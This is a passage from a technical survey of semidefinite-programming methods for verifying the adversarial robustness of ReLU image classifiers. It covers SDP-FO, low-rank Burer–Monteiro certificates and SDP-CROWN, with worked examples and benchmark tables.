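A variational autoencoder has two networks. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, each with a typical spread, and the decoder turns such a list back into an image. Dathathri and colleagues asked whether the decoder still reproduces the original image when every number shifts by up to a given multiple of its spread. They required the squared Euclidean distance between the decoder's output and the original to stay below 40.97, the median squared distance between an MNIST image and its nearest neighbour of another class.

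The squared distance is quadratic in the decoder's output, so it can be used directly in $\phi$, whereas a linear program would have to replace it with something linear. The decoder has about 10,000 activations, and each instance took less than 7 hours. For shifts up to 0.1 spreads, the verified share of 100 images closely matched the upper limit set by PGD attacks. SDP-FO verified half of the images at about 0.5 spreads, while interval arithmetic verified half only up to about 0.01. Interval arithmetic, the only baseline, is weak for this property because it bounds each pixel's error separately and adds up the worst cases.

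### Later results on the same networks

Seven of these networks became a common benchmark, which later papers call the SDP-FO benchmarks. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) verified them by splitting unstable neurons into cases and bounding each case with bound propagation. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) introduced BICCOS, which adds constraints learned from cases already decided. The next table gives verified accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 0.3 for the MNIST network and 2/255 for the others. Networks marked "-4" were trained at twice the usual radius. The SDP-FO figures come from the 2020 paper and use 100 or 500 test images, while all other figures use the first 200.

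| Network | PGD limit | CROWN | SDP-FO | β-CROWN | BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 76.5% | 1.0% | 43.4% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 50.0% | 35.5% | 39.6% | 44.0% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv-4 | 49.5% | 41.5% | 40.0% | 46.0% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 53.0% | 23.5% | 39.6% | 41.5% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix-4 | 57.5% | 38.0% | 47.8% | 50.5% | 56.0% |
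| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 65.0% | 21.5% | 32.8% | 46.5% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv-4 | 63.5% | 43.5% | 46.0% | 54.0% | 62.0% |

β-CROWN took between 6 and 50 seconds per image and BICCOS between 2 and 18. *Beta-CROWN* puts SDP-FO at 2 to 3 hours per wrong class, or 5,400 hours on one graphics processor for 200 images. On two of the networks, β-CROWN also gave the tighter bound for all 100 images tested, in 3 minutes each compared with 178. Its advantage comes from the search, since each case still uses a linear relaxation.

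The CROWN column also makes the 2020 headline gain on CIFAR-10 look smaller. On CNN-A-Mix, a single run of bound propagation, which takes less than a second, verified 23.5% of images, whereas the linear program in the 2020 paper verified 5.8%. A linear program is at least as tight as CROWN when both use the same intermediate bounds, so the 2020 programs probably used much looser intermediate bounds. The semidefinite relaxation verified 16 points more than CROWN on this network, compared with 34 points more than the linear program. On CNN-A-Adv-4 it had no advantage over CROWN. The MNIST result is more convincing, because CROWN verified only 1% of images on the network for radius 0.3. These later tests did not include the network behind the headline MNIST result, which was trained and tested at radius 0.1.

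*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) reported improvements on all seven networks between β-CROWN and BICCOS. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) reached 51.5% on CNN-B-Adv. Its rerun of BICCOS gave 51.0% there, 3.5 points below the published figure, so small differences between the newest methods mean little. The best verifiers still leave more than ten points undecided on CNN-B-Adv, but at most 4.5 points on each of the other six networks. For ℓ2 balls, Chiu and colleagues test linear bounds derived from the semidefinite relaxation on two of the same networks.

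## Low-rank factorisation and proofs of global optimality

SDP-FO saves memory by working on the dual, so it never stores the lifted matrix. The Burer–Monteiro factorisation (2003) works on the lifted matrix $P=UU^\top$ but stores only the factor $U$, which has one row per variable and $r$ columns.

### A thin factor in place of the matrix

Every matrix of the form $UU^\top$ is positive semidefinite, so the program no longer needs its hardest constraint. The rows of $U$ are the vectors $\vec e,\vec x_1,\vec z_1,\dots$ of the vector picture, and if $U$ has $r$ columns, these vectors lie in $r$ dimensions. With one column, every vector is a plain number and the program is the original verification problem, while with as many columns as rows it is the Shor relaxation. In the two-neuron network, the largest output is 2 with one column and 2.414 with two, which matches the relaxation because its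 optimal vectors lie in a plane.

For the MNIST network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, a factor with ten columns has 11,350 entries, compared with 644,680 distinct entries in the lifted matrix.

If the relaxation is exact, the network's worst-case run gives a rank-one solution. When it is nearly exact, a low-rank solution is plausible but not guaranteed. Papalia, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *An Overview of the Burer-Monteiro Method for Certifiable Robot Perception*, report that such solutions are typical in robotics problems, where factorised solvers handle matrices with tens of thousands of rows in seconds on a laptop. Any semidefinite program with $m$ constraints that has a solution has one whose rank $r$ satisfies $r(r+1)/2\le m$. The MNIST program has 2,135 constraints, so a factor with 64 columns is always enough to represent a solution.

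However, the factorised problem is non-convex. In the two-neuron network, flipping the sign of the second column of $U$ gives the same matrix $P$ and thus another optimal factor. Halfway between the two factors, the second column is zero. Both hidden values are then 1.207 while both neurons have input 1, which violates the ReLU equation.

A local solver can therefore stop too early. With one column and the input $(-0.5,0)$, both neurons are off, and small changes to the input leave the output at 0. A solver that starts there finds no local improvement, even though 0 is not an upper bound on the output. No value found by a local solver proves an upper bound, since only a dual point can do that.

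### Building the proof from a stationary point

The solver's stopping point supplies a candidate for that dual point. The dual matrix of the Shor relaxation is $R=dE-C-\sum_j\tau_jA_j$, where $C$ holds the objective, each $A_j$ a constraint and $E$ the constant entry. At a stationary point of the factorised problem, setting the derivative with respect to $U$ to zero gives

$$RU=0 .$$

Each multiplier $\tau_j$ is non-negative and is zero unless its constraint holds with equality. Multiplying $RU=0$ by $U^\top$ and taking the trace then gives $d=\langle C,UU^\top\rangle$, so $d$ equals the value the solver found.

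The only condition left to check is $R\succeq0$. If the smallest eigenvalue of $R$ is non-negative, $d$ is a proved bound and $UU^\top$ is a global optimum of the relaxation. If the smallest eigenvalue is $-\delta<0$, then $d+\delta T$ is still a valid bound, where $T$ is an upper bound on the trace of $P$. Papalia and colleagues recommend testing positive semidefiniteness by attempting a Cholesky factorisation of $R$ plus a small multiple of the identity, which fails if $R$ has a clearly negative eigenvalue.

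Take the two-neuron network at its true worst input, $(1,0)$, where both hidden values are 1 and $d=2$. One valid choice of multipliers puts a weight of 1 on $1-x_1^2\ge0$ and on each ReLU equation. In the order $(1,x_1,x_2,z_1,z_2)$ this gives

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\0&1&0&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\0&0&0&-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12&1&0\\-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12&\tfrac12&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

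Its smallest eigenvalue is $-0.366$, so the test fails. No other multipliers would pass, because $x_2=0$ lies strictly inside its interval. The weight on $1-x_2^2\ge0$ must therefore be zero, which leaves a zero on the diagonal of $R$ in a row with other non-zero entries. The corrected bound, with $T=7$, is 4.56, which is valid but worse than the 4 from interval arithmetic.

### Adding a column when the test fails

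When the test fails, the eigenvector for the negative eigenvalue also gives a direction in which to continue. Here the eigenvalue is $-0.366$ and its eigenvector is proportional to $(0,0,1,0.366,-0.366)$. Appending this vector to $U$ as a second column, multiplied by a small step $t$, changes $\vec x_2$ to $(0,t)$, and the output can then rise to $1+\sqrt{1+t^2}$. When the solver runs again from this point, it can reach $t=1$ and an output of 2.414. The multipliers there give a matrix $R$ whose smallest eigenvalue is zero, which proves that 2.414 is the optimum of the relaxation.

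Papalia and colleagues call this procedure the Riemannian staircase when the local solver works on a smooth surface defined by the constraints. *Certifiable Factor Graph Optimization* (2026) writes it out as a loop:

1. Find a stationary point with the current number of columns.
2. Compute its multipliers, the matrix $R$ and the smallest eigenvalue.
3. If that eigenvalue is non-negative, stop.
4. Otherwise append a column of zeros, move along the eigenvector in that column, and go back to step 1.

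*Deterministic guarantees for Burer-Monteiro factorizations of smooth semidefinite programs* (2018) proves that, in a smooth program, a point is globally optimal if it satisfies the first- and second-order optimality conditions and its factor has linearly dependent columns. Appending a zero column makes the columns dependent, so a point that isn't globally optimal must then have a direction of improvement.

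The theory is less clear on how many columns a solver needs to avoid bad local optima. According to *The non-convex Burer-Monteiro approach works on smooth semidefinite programs* (2016), Burer and Monteiro's 2005 condition was $r(r+1)/2>m$, with an exception for flat regions of the objective. The 2016 paper removes the exception for almost all objectives. For the MNIST network, the condition means 65 columns, or 73,775 entries. *Rank optimality for the Burer-Monteiro factorization* (2018) shows that with fewer columns a solver can get stuck even if a low-rank optimum exists. *The Burer-Monteiro SDP method can fail even above the Barvinok-Pataki bound* (2022) constructs some objectives for which bad local optima persist even when the number of columns is proportional to the number of rows. These results concern programs with equality constraints, so they are only a guide for ReLU networks.

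### When the multipliers are unique

The test takes little computation only if the stationary point has a single set of multipliers, in which case the linear system $RU=0$ has one solution. Otherwise some solutions may pass the test while others fail, and Papalia and colleagues note that finding one that passes generally takes as much computation as solving the original semidefinite program.

*Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (Chiu and Zhang, 2022) proved that the multipliers for a ReLU network are unique at any point where, in the vector picture, each neuron's input vector has a non-zero component along $\vec e$ and another perpendicular to it. If the point is also globally optimal and $r$ is at least the highest rank of any solution to the relaxation, the multipliers prove that the point is optimal. The same Zhang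 wrote the 2020 exactness theorem, and the experiments in that paper already used a two-column factorisation.

This condition fails whenever the relaxation is exact and the solver finds the rank-one solution, because a rank-one solution makes the perpendicular component zero for every neuron. Chiu and Zhang call the condition mild, comparing it to the assumption that training never stops at the corner of a ReLU. Their comparison fits the component along $\vec e$, which is zero only when a neuron is exactly at its switching point, but not the perpendicular component.

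A single neuron shows the consequence. Let $x$ range over $[-1,3]$ and maximise $z=\max(0,x)$. The solution $x=z=3$ has rank one and is globally optimal. The stationarity conditions fix a weight of $\tfrac14$ on the interval constraint, but they allow any weight $\lambda\ge\tfrac13$ on the ReLU equation, paired with a weight of $3\lambda-1$ on $z\ge x$. The matrix $R$ is positive semidefinite only for $\lambda\le1$. With $\lambda=\tfrac12$ the multipliers prove the exact bound of 3:

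$$3-z=\tfrac14(x+1)(3-x)+\tfrac12(z-x)+\tfrac12z(x-z)+\tfrac14(x-z)^2+\tfrac14(z-3)^2 .$$

With $\lambda=2$ the smallest eigenvalue is $-1.57$, and the corrected bound of about 33 is valid but far too loose. A solver that returned $\lambda=2$ would report a failure even at the correct solution.

### What the low-rank verifier achieved

Chiu and Zhang's verifier sets the first column of $U$ to the network's values at an input found by a PGD attack, fills the other columns with small random numbers, and runs the general-purpose nonlinear solver Knitro. It then applies the eigenvalue test and adds a column if the test fails. In their experience, at most ten columns were needed to reduce the duality gap to $10^{-8}$.

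They tested three MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, on an Apple laptop. The table shows the share of the first 1,000 correctly classified images that each method certified and the average time per image. The version with intermediate bounds computes them by solving two linear programs for each hidden neuron. The linear column uses the same bounds. α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier built on bound propagation, had a limit of 300 seconds.

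| Training, ball and radius | PGD limit | Low-rank, with bounds | Low-rank, no bounds | α,β-CROWN | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attacks, ℓ2, 1.0 | 77.4% | 76.2%, 47 s | 75.7%, 28 s | 67.2%, 24 s | 20.9%, 8 s |
| PGD attacks, ℓ2, 1.5 | 47.1% | 41.1%, 56 s | 39.2%, 20 s | 24.8%, 138 s | 1.1%, 11 s |
| Linear relaxation, ℓ2, 1.0 | 75.5% | 73.0%, 218 s | 70.8%, 29 s | 64.1%, 10 s | 41.1%, 16 s |
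| Ordinary, ℓ2, 0.7 | 48.5% | 38.1%, 156 s | 18.7%, 30 s | 12.4%, 253 s | 3.7%, 19 s |
| PGD attacks, ℓ∞, 0.1 | 83.1% | 79.1%, 87 s | 76.0%, 124 s | 79.1%, 2 s | 31.4%, 16 s |
| PGD attacks, ℓ∞, 0.15 | 62.6% | 48.4%, 127 s | 36.6%, 125 s | 53.5%, 22 s | 1.1%, 15 s |
| Linear relaxation, ℓ∞, 0.1 | 86.8% | 85.5%, 125 s | 82.8%, 163 s | 81.8%, 0.2 s | 82.9%, 13 s |

For ℓ2 balls, the low-rank verifier with bounds certified the most images in all nine of Chiu and Zhang's tests, and it left only 1.2% of images undecided in the first row of their results. But for ℓ∞ balls, it beat α,β-CROWN in five of nine tests, tied in two and lost in two, and it was slower in all nine.

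The α,β-CROWN times for ℓ∞ balls are hard to interpret. In the last row, the low-rank verifier certified at least 37 images that α,β-CROWN did not. If α,β-CROWN had run to the 300-second limit on those images, its average time over all 1,000 images would be at least 11 seconds, but the reported average is 0.2 seconds. Either the average excludes undecided images or the search stopped early, in which case α,β-CROWN might have certified more images with more time.

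The relaxation loosened with depth when it omitted intermediate bounds. Chiu and Zhang compared average bounds on networks with four, six and nine layers of 100 neurons, over ten images and nine wrong classes each. For ℓ2 balls, the relaxation without intermediate bounds was looser than the linear program at nine layers, while the version with them stayed clearly tighter at every depth. This supports the 2018 finding that wide, deep networks need intermediate bounds. Chiu and Zhang report no verified accuracy for these deeper networks.

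### Factorising the doubly non-negative relaxation

Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the factorisation to the doubly non-negative relaxation, which also requires every entry of $UU^\top$ to be non-negative. They give $U$ two columns and solve the problem with Knitro, starting from the network's values at the centre of the input set.

The added constraints make the multipliers non-unique. In an actual run of the network, each neuron's output $z$ or its negative part $r$ is zero. Ten hidden neurons have 20 such values, and at least 145 products of two different values are zero, so at least 145 constraints hold with equality. The factor has only 40 entries for these values, so the gradients of those constraints can't be linearly independent.

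Zhang and colleagues therefore search for multipliers that pass the test. They keep $U$ fixed and solve

$$\max_{\tau,d,\theta}\;\theta\quad\text{subject to}\quad R-\theta I\succeq0,\quad RU=0,$$

where the multipliers must also have the right signs and be zero for constraints that don't hold with equality. For the single neuron above, the search would move $\lambda$ into the range from $\tfrac13$ to 1. Since Knitro meets the stationarity conditions only approximately, they allow small errors, sized to match the solver's own. An optimum of at least zero proves that $U$ is globally optimal. A negative optimum shows that it isn't, provided that the relaxation satisfies a condition such as strict feasibility.

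With only two columns, every variable becomes a vector in a plane, and non-negative products mean that no two vectors are more than 90 degrees apart. The vectors therefore all fit into a quarter of the plane, so a rotation makes their coordinates non-negative, and the matrix is completely positive. By Brown and colleagues' theorem, such a matrix represents a mixture of real runs. The two-column problem therefore has the same optimum as the original verification problem, and its local optima, like attacks, can miss the worst case but never exceed it. The value of a local optimum is not a proof by itself, so the proof depends entirely on the certificate search. On the two-neuron network, for example, two columns can reach an output of only 2, while the relaxation's optimum is 2.162, so the certificate search would have to fail. Reaching 2.162 would take at least three columns.

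Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of random networks, input range and exact solver as Brown and colleagues. They varied the width of a single hidden layer and the number of four-neuron layers, with 100 networks for each configuration. On networks with one hidden layer of ten neurons, the two-column method found the global optimum in 95% of queries, and the search certified each of these. Across all configurations, the rate ranged from 84% to 100%. The doubly non-negative relaxation was exact in all but two instances, so nearly all failures came from local optima. The search never certified a suboptimal solution, but it timed out on a correct one in about one in 1,300 queries.

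These results are encouraging about tightness, but they don't yet show a saving in computation. Zhang and colleagues search for the certificate with an interior-point method, on a matrix as large as the one in the relaxation that the factorisation was meant to avoid. Solving that relaxation directly would give the bound without any factorisation. Their timing comparison, in which the factorised solver scales much better, covers only the step that finds $U$. It also uses a toy network with all weights equal to 1 and a single allowed input, so evaluating the network once gives the answer. Any multipliers that pass the test are enough for a proof, so a faster search could stop well before reaching its optimum. Zhang and colleagues leave that search, and a rule for adding columns to $U$, to future work.

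## Linear bounds derived from semidefinite relaxations

SDP-FO and the low-rank verifier both run a numerical solver on the relaxation of a whole network. It takes less computation to relax a single ReLU layer over an ℓ2 ball and solve that small program analytically. The solution is a linear bound on the layer, which bound propagation can use in place of its usual one. *SDP-CROWN* introduced this method, which adds only one parameter per layer to those α-CROWN already optimises.

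### Where bound propagation loses on a ball

When the inputs $a_1,\dots,a_{100}$ of 100 ReLUs range over the unit ball centred at zero, the maximum sum of their outputs is 10, reached at $a_i=0.1$ for every $i$.

Bound propagation first finds an interval for each neuron. Each input can reach $-1$ and $1$ on its own, so the triangle's upper edge is $z_i\le\tfrac12a_i+\tfrac12$. Adding the 100 edges gives

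$$\sum_iz_i\;\le\;\tfrac12\sum_ia_i+50 .$$

The largest value of $\sum_i a_i$ over the ball is 10, so the bound is $\tfrac12\cdot 10+50=55$. This maximization is exact, so all the looseness comes from the offset of 50. A ReLU's output is $\tfrac12a_i+\tfrac12|a_i|$, so the full offset of $\tfrac12$ is necessary only when $|a_i|=1$, which can hold for only one neuron at a time in the ball. A linear program with the same triangles and the exact ball also gives 55.

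### Solving one layer's relaxation on paper

Let the inputs $a$ of a layer lie in a ball with centre $\bar a$ and radius $\rho$, and let $c$ be the weights that the rest of the network puts on the layer's outputs. For a chosen slope vector $g$, we want the largest offset $h$ for which

$$c^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(a)\;\ge\;g^\top a+h\quad\text{everywhere in the ball.}$$

Split each input as $a_i=z_i-r_i$ with $z_i,r_i\ge0$ and $z_ir_i=0$, as Brown and colleagues do. The best offset is the minimum of $\sum_i\big[(c_i-g_i)z_i+g_ir_i\big]$ over the ball. The ball constraint contains only squares of the $z_i$ and $r_i$, so the relaxation needs no products between different neurons. One 3×3 matrix per neuron is enough:

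$$\begin{pmatrix}1&P[z_i]&P[r_i]\\P[z_i]&P[z_i^2]&0\\P[r_i]&0&P[r_i^2]\end{pmatrix}\succeq0,\qquad P[z_i]\ge0,\quad P[r_i]\ge0 .$$

Now take the dual, with a multiplier $\tfrac12\lambda$ on the ball constraint. The problem separates into one minimisation per neuron, of

$$p_iP[z_i]+q_iP[r_i]+\tfrac\lambda2\big(P[z_i^2]+P[r_i^2]\big),\qquad p_i=c_i-g_i-\lambda\bar a_i,\quad q_i=g_i+\lambda\bar a_i .$$

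Because of the zero entry, Agler's theorem splits the 3×3 matrix into two 2×2 matrices, one for the active state and one for the inactive state. Each neuron is thus a mixture of the two states, and the minimum occurs at whichever is lower. In the active state the minimum of $p_iz+\tfrac\lambda2z^2$ over $z\ge0$ is $-\min(p_i,0)^2/(2\lambda)$, and the inactive state gives the same expression with $q_i$. Adding up the neurons proves the theorem in *SDP-CROWN*. For every $g$ and every $\lambda>0$, the inequality holds with

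$$h=-\tfrac12\Big(\lambda\big(\rho^2-\lVert\bar a\rVert_2^2\big)+\tfrac1\lambda\lVert\phi\rVert_2^2\Big),\qquad\phi_i=\min\{\,c_i-g_i-\lambda\bar a_i,\;\;g_i+\lambda\bar a_i,\;\;0\,\}.$$

A verifier can stop optimising $\lambda$ at any point and still have a valid bound.

If the centre is zero, the best choice is $\lambda=\lVert\phi\rVert_2/\rho$, and the offset becomes $-\rho\lVert\min\{c-g,g,0\}\rVert_2$. In the example, $c_i=-1$ and the triangle's slope gives $g_i=-\tfrac12$, so every $\phi_i$ is $-\tfrac12$ and $\lVert\phi\rVert_2=5$. The result is

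$$\sum_iz_i\;\le\;\tfrac12\sum_ia_i+5\;\le\;10 ,$$

which is exact. Behind the new offset is one parabola per neuron, $\tfrac12|a_i|\le2.5a_i^2+0.025$. The squares add up to at most 1, so the right-hand sides add up to at most 5.

For a ball centred at zero, this offset is the largest valid one for every slope, because some point of the ball attains it. With the slopes from the triangle relaxation, bound propagation has the offset $-\rho\lVert\min\{g,0\}\rVert_1$, so the improvement is the ratio of the $\ell_1$ norm of $\min\{g,0\}$ to its $\ell_2$ norm. This ratio is at most $\sqrt n$ for $n$ neurons, and the example reaches this maximum, with 50 for bound propagation against 5 for the semidefinite bound.

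The new bound also improves on the triangle relaxation for the two-neuron network when the network's inputs range over the unit disc instead of the box. The true maximum is still 2. The neurons' inputs $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ fill a disc of radius $\sqrt2$, so the new bound is $x_1+\sqrt2\cdot\tfrac1{\sqrt2}=x_1+1\le2$. The triangle relaxation gives $x_1+\sqrt2\le1+\sqrt2\approx2.414$.

### Using the bound in a deep network

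The backward pass stays the same as in α-CROWN. At each layer it takes the slopes from the triangle relaxation, replaces the offset with the new one, and passes the linear function to the previous layer. Gradient ascent tunes the slopes and the values of $\lambda$ together, using 300 steps in the experiments.

Each layer needs a ball that contains its possible inputs. Its centre is the layer's input when the network runs on $\bar x$. A ReLU never moves two points further apart, and a weight matrix $W$ stretches distances by at most $\lVert W\rVert_2$, so a valid radius for layer $k$ is

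$$\rho_k=\lVert W^k\rVert_2\cdots\lVert W^1\rVert_2\,\rho .$$

The formula for the centre in *SDP-CROWN* multiplies $\bar x$ by the weight matrices but omits the ReLUs, which is correct only if no earlier ReLU changes its input at $\bar x$. Power iteration, the usual way to estimate the norm $\lVert W\rVert_2$, approaches it from below, so a strict proof needs a safety margin or an exact decomposition.

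The paper works through a network with two hidden layers that computes $-|x_1-x_2|$, on the disc of radius 1 around $(1,1)$. Its new bound is $-\sqrt2$, the true minimum, while bound propagation gives $-2$ because it uses interval arithmetic for the second layer. Propagating linear bounds instead shows that the inputs to the second-layer neurons stay within $\pm\sqrt2$, and the triangle relaxation then also gives $-\sqrt2$. The example therefore illustrates the recursion but doesn't show an advantage over bound propagation.

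*Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) uses far more computation to get linear bounds on hidden layers, solving a separate semidefinite program for each direction, with at least two directions per neuron.

### When the centre is not zero

The bound can be loose when the ball is not centred at zero. For example, the interval $[-1,3]$ is a one-dimensional ball with centre 1 and radius 2. The triangle's slope is $\tfrac34$, and the best $\lambda$ is $\tfrac14$, which gives $z\le\tfrac34a+0.875$. The S-procedure gave the same offset for this neuron. The triangle's offset is 0.75, so the new bound on the output, 3.125, is worse than α-CROWN's bound of 3.

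An extension in the appendix of *SDP-CROWN* adds the upper edge of the triangle relaxation to the layer's constraints, with one more multiplier per neuron. The extended formula reduces to the α-CROWN bound as $\lambda$ goes to zero, so with the best multipliers it is never looser than α-CROWN. The extension also replaces the ball with an axis-aligned ellipsoid.

### The 2025 experiments

The ball's radius grows with the product of the spectral norms $\lVert W^k\rVert_2$, which is also an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Chiu, Zhang and their two co-authors therefore retrained nine network designs from earlier papers for their experiments to keep these norms small. They trained each network normally, then trained a new copy from scratch to imitate its outputs, with a penalty on the norms. This reduced accuracy somewhat. The MNIST networks classify 79% to 89.5% of test images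 correctly, and the CIFAR-10 networks 51% to 74%.

The table gives verified accuracy on 200 images for ℓ2 balls. "Lipschitz product" certifies an image if its margin exceeds the largest change that the product of the norms allows within the ball. β-CROWN searches over cases, with a limit of 300 seconds per image.

| Network | Radius | PGD limit | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | Lipschitz product | SDP-CROWN |
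|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers of 100 | 1.0 | 54% | 1.5% | 36% | 29% | 32.5%, 2.5 s |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 0.3 | 84.5% | 0% | 16% | 77.5% | 81.5%, 12 s |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 0.3 | 84% | 0% | 0% | 77% | 79.5%, 88 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 24/255 | 55.5% | 7.5% | 20% | 39% | 49%, 12 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 24/255 | 59.5% | 0% | 3% | 33% | 49.5%, 16 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 24/255 | 47% | 24.5% | 35.5% | 36.5% | 42.5%, 10 s |
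| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | 24/255 | 52.5% | 6% | 17.5% | 33% | 43.5%, 9 s |
| CIFAR-10, ConvDeep | 24/255 | 50.5% | 22.5% | 30.5% | 39.5% | 46%, 25 s |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 8/255 | 72.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 47.5% | 63.5%, 73 s |

The last network is the largest, with 62,464 hidden neurons, about ten times as many as the convolutional networks that SDP-FO needed hours to verify. The paper's count of 65,546 neurons also includes the 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs.

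The Lipschitz product, which multiplies nine or fewer numbers, beats β-CROWN on eight of the nine networks. This result reflects the networks as much as the methods, because training made the product small. The semidefinite bound's lead over the Lipschitz product, 2.5 to 16.5 points, is a fairer measure of what it adds. Computing the Lipschitz constant with a semidefinite program instead of a product gained at most 2 points in the cases where the computation finished.

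On the small fully connected network, the linear program with the tightest possible intermediate bounds verified 9% of images. The low-rank verifier of Chiu and Zhang verified 53%, taking about 0.3 hours per image. The 53% is doubtful because when Chiu and colleagues tested the same network at the same radius in 2026, their PGD attack left at most 50.5% of images robust. The results for α-CROWN, SDP-CROWN and the Lipschitz product are identical in both papers, so the images are probably the same, and some of the low-rank certificates may be wrong.

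### Geometric loss and functional loss

Ordinary training does not keep the spectral norms small. Chiu and colleagues tested five networks trained without such a penalty, and the product of the norms ranged from 325 to 1,132. A ball with a radius hundreds of times that of the input ball gives almost no information about a layer's values. Their method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, addresses two causes of looseness.

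Geometric loss comes from enclosing a layer's possible inputs in a set that is too large. An example uses a weight matrix from the appendix of *SDP-CROWN*. Let $x$ range over the unit disc, let

$$a_1=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2,\qquad a_2=\tfrac32x_1-\tfrac12x_2 ,$$

and maximise $z_1+z_2$. The inputs $(a_1,a_2)$ fill a tilted ellipse. With a slope of $\tfrac12$ for both neurons, the bound depends on what we put around that ellipse.

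| Enclosing set | Bound on $z_1+z_2$ |
|---|---|
| Box with half-widths 0.707 and 1.581 | 2.144 |
| Disc of radius 1.618 | 2.144 |
| Upright ellipse with semi-axes 0.851 and 1.902 | 2.042 |
| The tilted ellipse itself | 2 |
| True maximum | 2 |

The paper gives a radius of 1.530 for the disc and semi-axes of 0.546 and 1.936 for the upright ellipse. With these dimensions, neither shape would contain the tilted ellipse, which reaches 1.618 from the centre and has a half-width of 0.707 in the first coordinate. In general, an upright ellipsoid can be too wide in some direction by a factor equal to the condition number of the rescaled weight matrix, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest stretching factor. The condition number is 1.6 here and can be arbitrarily large.

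Functional loss comes from the linear bound itself, even when the enclosing set is exact. Suppose two neurons have inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, where $x$ lies in the disc of radius 2 around $(1,1)$, and we want to maximise the sum of their outputs, $z_1+z_2$. The true maximum is $2+2\sqrt2\approx4.828$. α-CROWN gives an upper bound of 5.121. SDP-CROWN uses α-CROWN's slope of $\tfrac34$ and gives 4.871, and adding the triangle's edge doesn't improve this bound. With any slope between $\tfrac12$ and 0.707, the same formula gives exactly $2+2\sqrt2$. Affine-image SDP-CROWN therefore optimises the slopes freely instead of taking them from the triangle.

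### Keeping the tilted ellipsoid

To use the tilted ellipsoid, each neuron needs its own multiplier $\lambda_j$ instead of one for the whole layer. Let $\delta=a-\bar a$ be the deviation of the layer's inputs from their centre. The derivation goes through as before, except that it now needs a number $\sigma$ that is at least $\sum_j\lambda_j\delta_j^2$ everywhere in the set. The offset is

$$h=-\tfrac12\Big(\sigma+\sum_j\Big(\frac{\phi_j^2}{\lambda_j}-\lambda_j\bar a_j^2\Big)\Big),$$

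with $\lambda_j$ in place of $\lambda$ in $\phi_j$.

Suppose the previous layer's values lie in an ellipsoid with semi-axes $d$ along the coordinates. Then $\delta=W\,\mathrm{diag}(d)\,u$ for some $u$ of length at most 1, and the condition on $\sigma$ becomes

$$\sigma I\succeq M,\qquad M=\mathrm{diag}(d)\,W^\top\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)\,W\,\mathrm{diag}(d).$$

In the tilted-ellipse example, $\lambda=(1,\tfrac13)$ makes $M$ diagonal with entries 1 and $\tfrac13$. So $\sigma=1$, the offset is $-1$, and the bound is $x_1+1\le2$.

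In a real layer, $M$ has one row per input and is usually full. Enforcing the condition exactly would require solving a large semidefinite program at every step, which the method is meant to avoid. SDP-CROWN in effect uses $\sigma=\lVert W\,\mathrm{diag}(d)\rVert_2^2\max_j\lambda_j$, which is valid but ignores the differences between the multipliers.

Chiu and colleagues replace the condition with scaled diagonal dominance. For any positive numbers $l_i$, no eigenvalue of $M$ exceeds

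$$\max_i\Big(M_{ii}+\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{l_j}{l_i}|M_{ij}|\Big).$$

This is Gershgorin's circle theorem, applied after rescaling the rows and columns in a way that leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. Computing it takes only additions and multiplications, and gradient ascent can tune the $l_i$ along with everything else. For example, the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

has a largest eigenvalue of 4.303. With equal $l_i$ the formula gives 5, and with $l_2/l_1=0.303$ it gives 4.303.

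The best scaling yields the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with its off-diagonal entries replaced by their absolute values. This loses the cancellation between positive and negative entries. For the random layer with 100 inputs, 100 neurons and weights of $\pm1$, with equal multipliers, the result is more than twice the largest eigenvalue of the original matrix. Since the offset grows with the square root of $\sigma$, it is about 1.5 times as large as necessary.

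Convolutional layers suit the condition better. The entry of $M$ for a pair of pixels can be non-zero only if some filter window covers both. With 4×4 filters on MNIST images, a pixel shares a window with at most 48 of the other 783 pixels, all nearby, so the large entries of $M$ lie close to the diagonal. The implementation computes only the non-zero entries, on a GPU.

The full theorem also includes the triangle's upper edge and an upright ellipsoid around the layer's inputs, each with its own multipliers. When that ellipsoid is the ball used in SDP-CROWN, one choice of multipliers cancels $M$ and recovers the SDP-CROWN bound. The new relaxation is therefore at least as tight as SDP-CROWN, provided that the optimiser finds good multipliers.

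### Results on ordinary and adversarially trained networks

The next table shows verified accuracy for the five networks without a norm penalty. SDP-CROWN ran with the triangle's edge included. BICCOS and the new method's branching version each had 150 seconds per image.

| Network and training | ℓ2 radius | PGD limit | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | BICCOS | Affine image | Affine image, branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
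| MNIST, ordinary | 0.15 | 98% | 3% | 42% | 30.5% | 69%, 10 s | 86.5%, 27 s |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.25 | 98.5% | 0% | 33% | 3.5% | 90.5%, 4 s | 96.5%, 7 s |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8/255 | 75.5% | 5% | 34.5% | 25% | 51.5%, 21 s | 61.5%, 40 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 63.5% | 0.5% | 9% | 13.5% | 39.5%, 25 s | 49%, 49 s |
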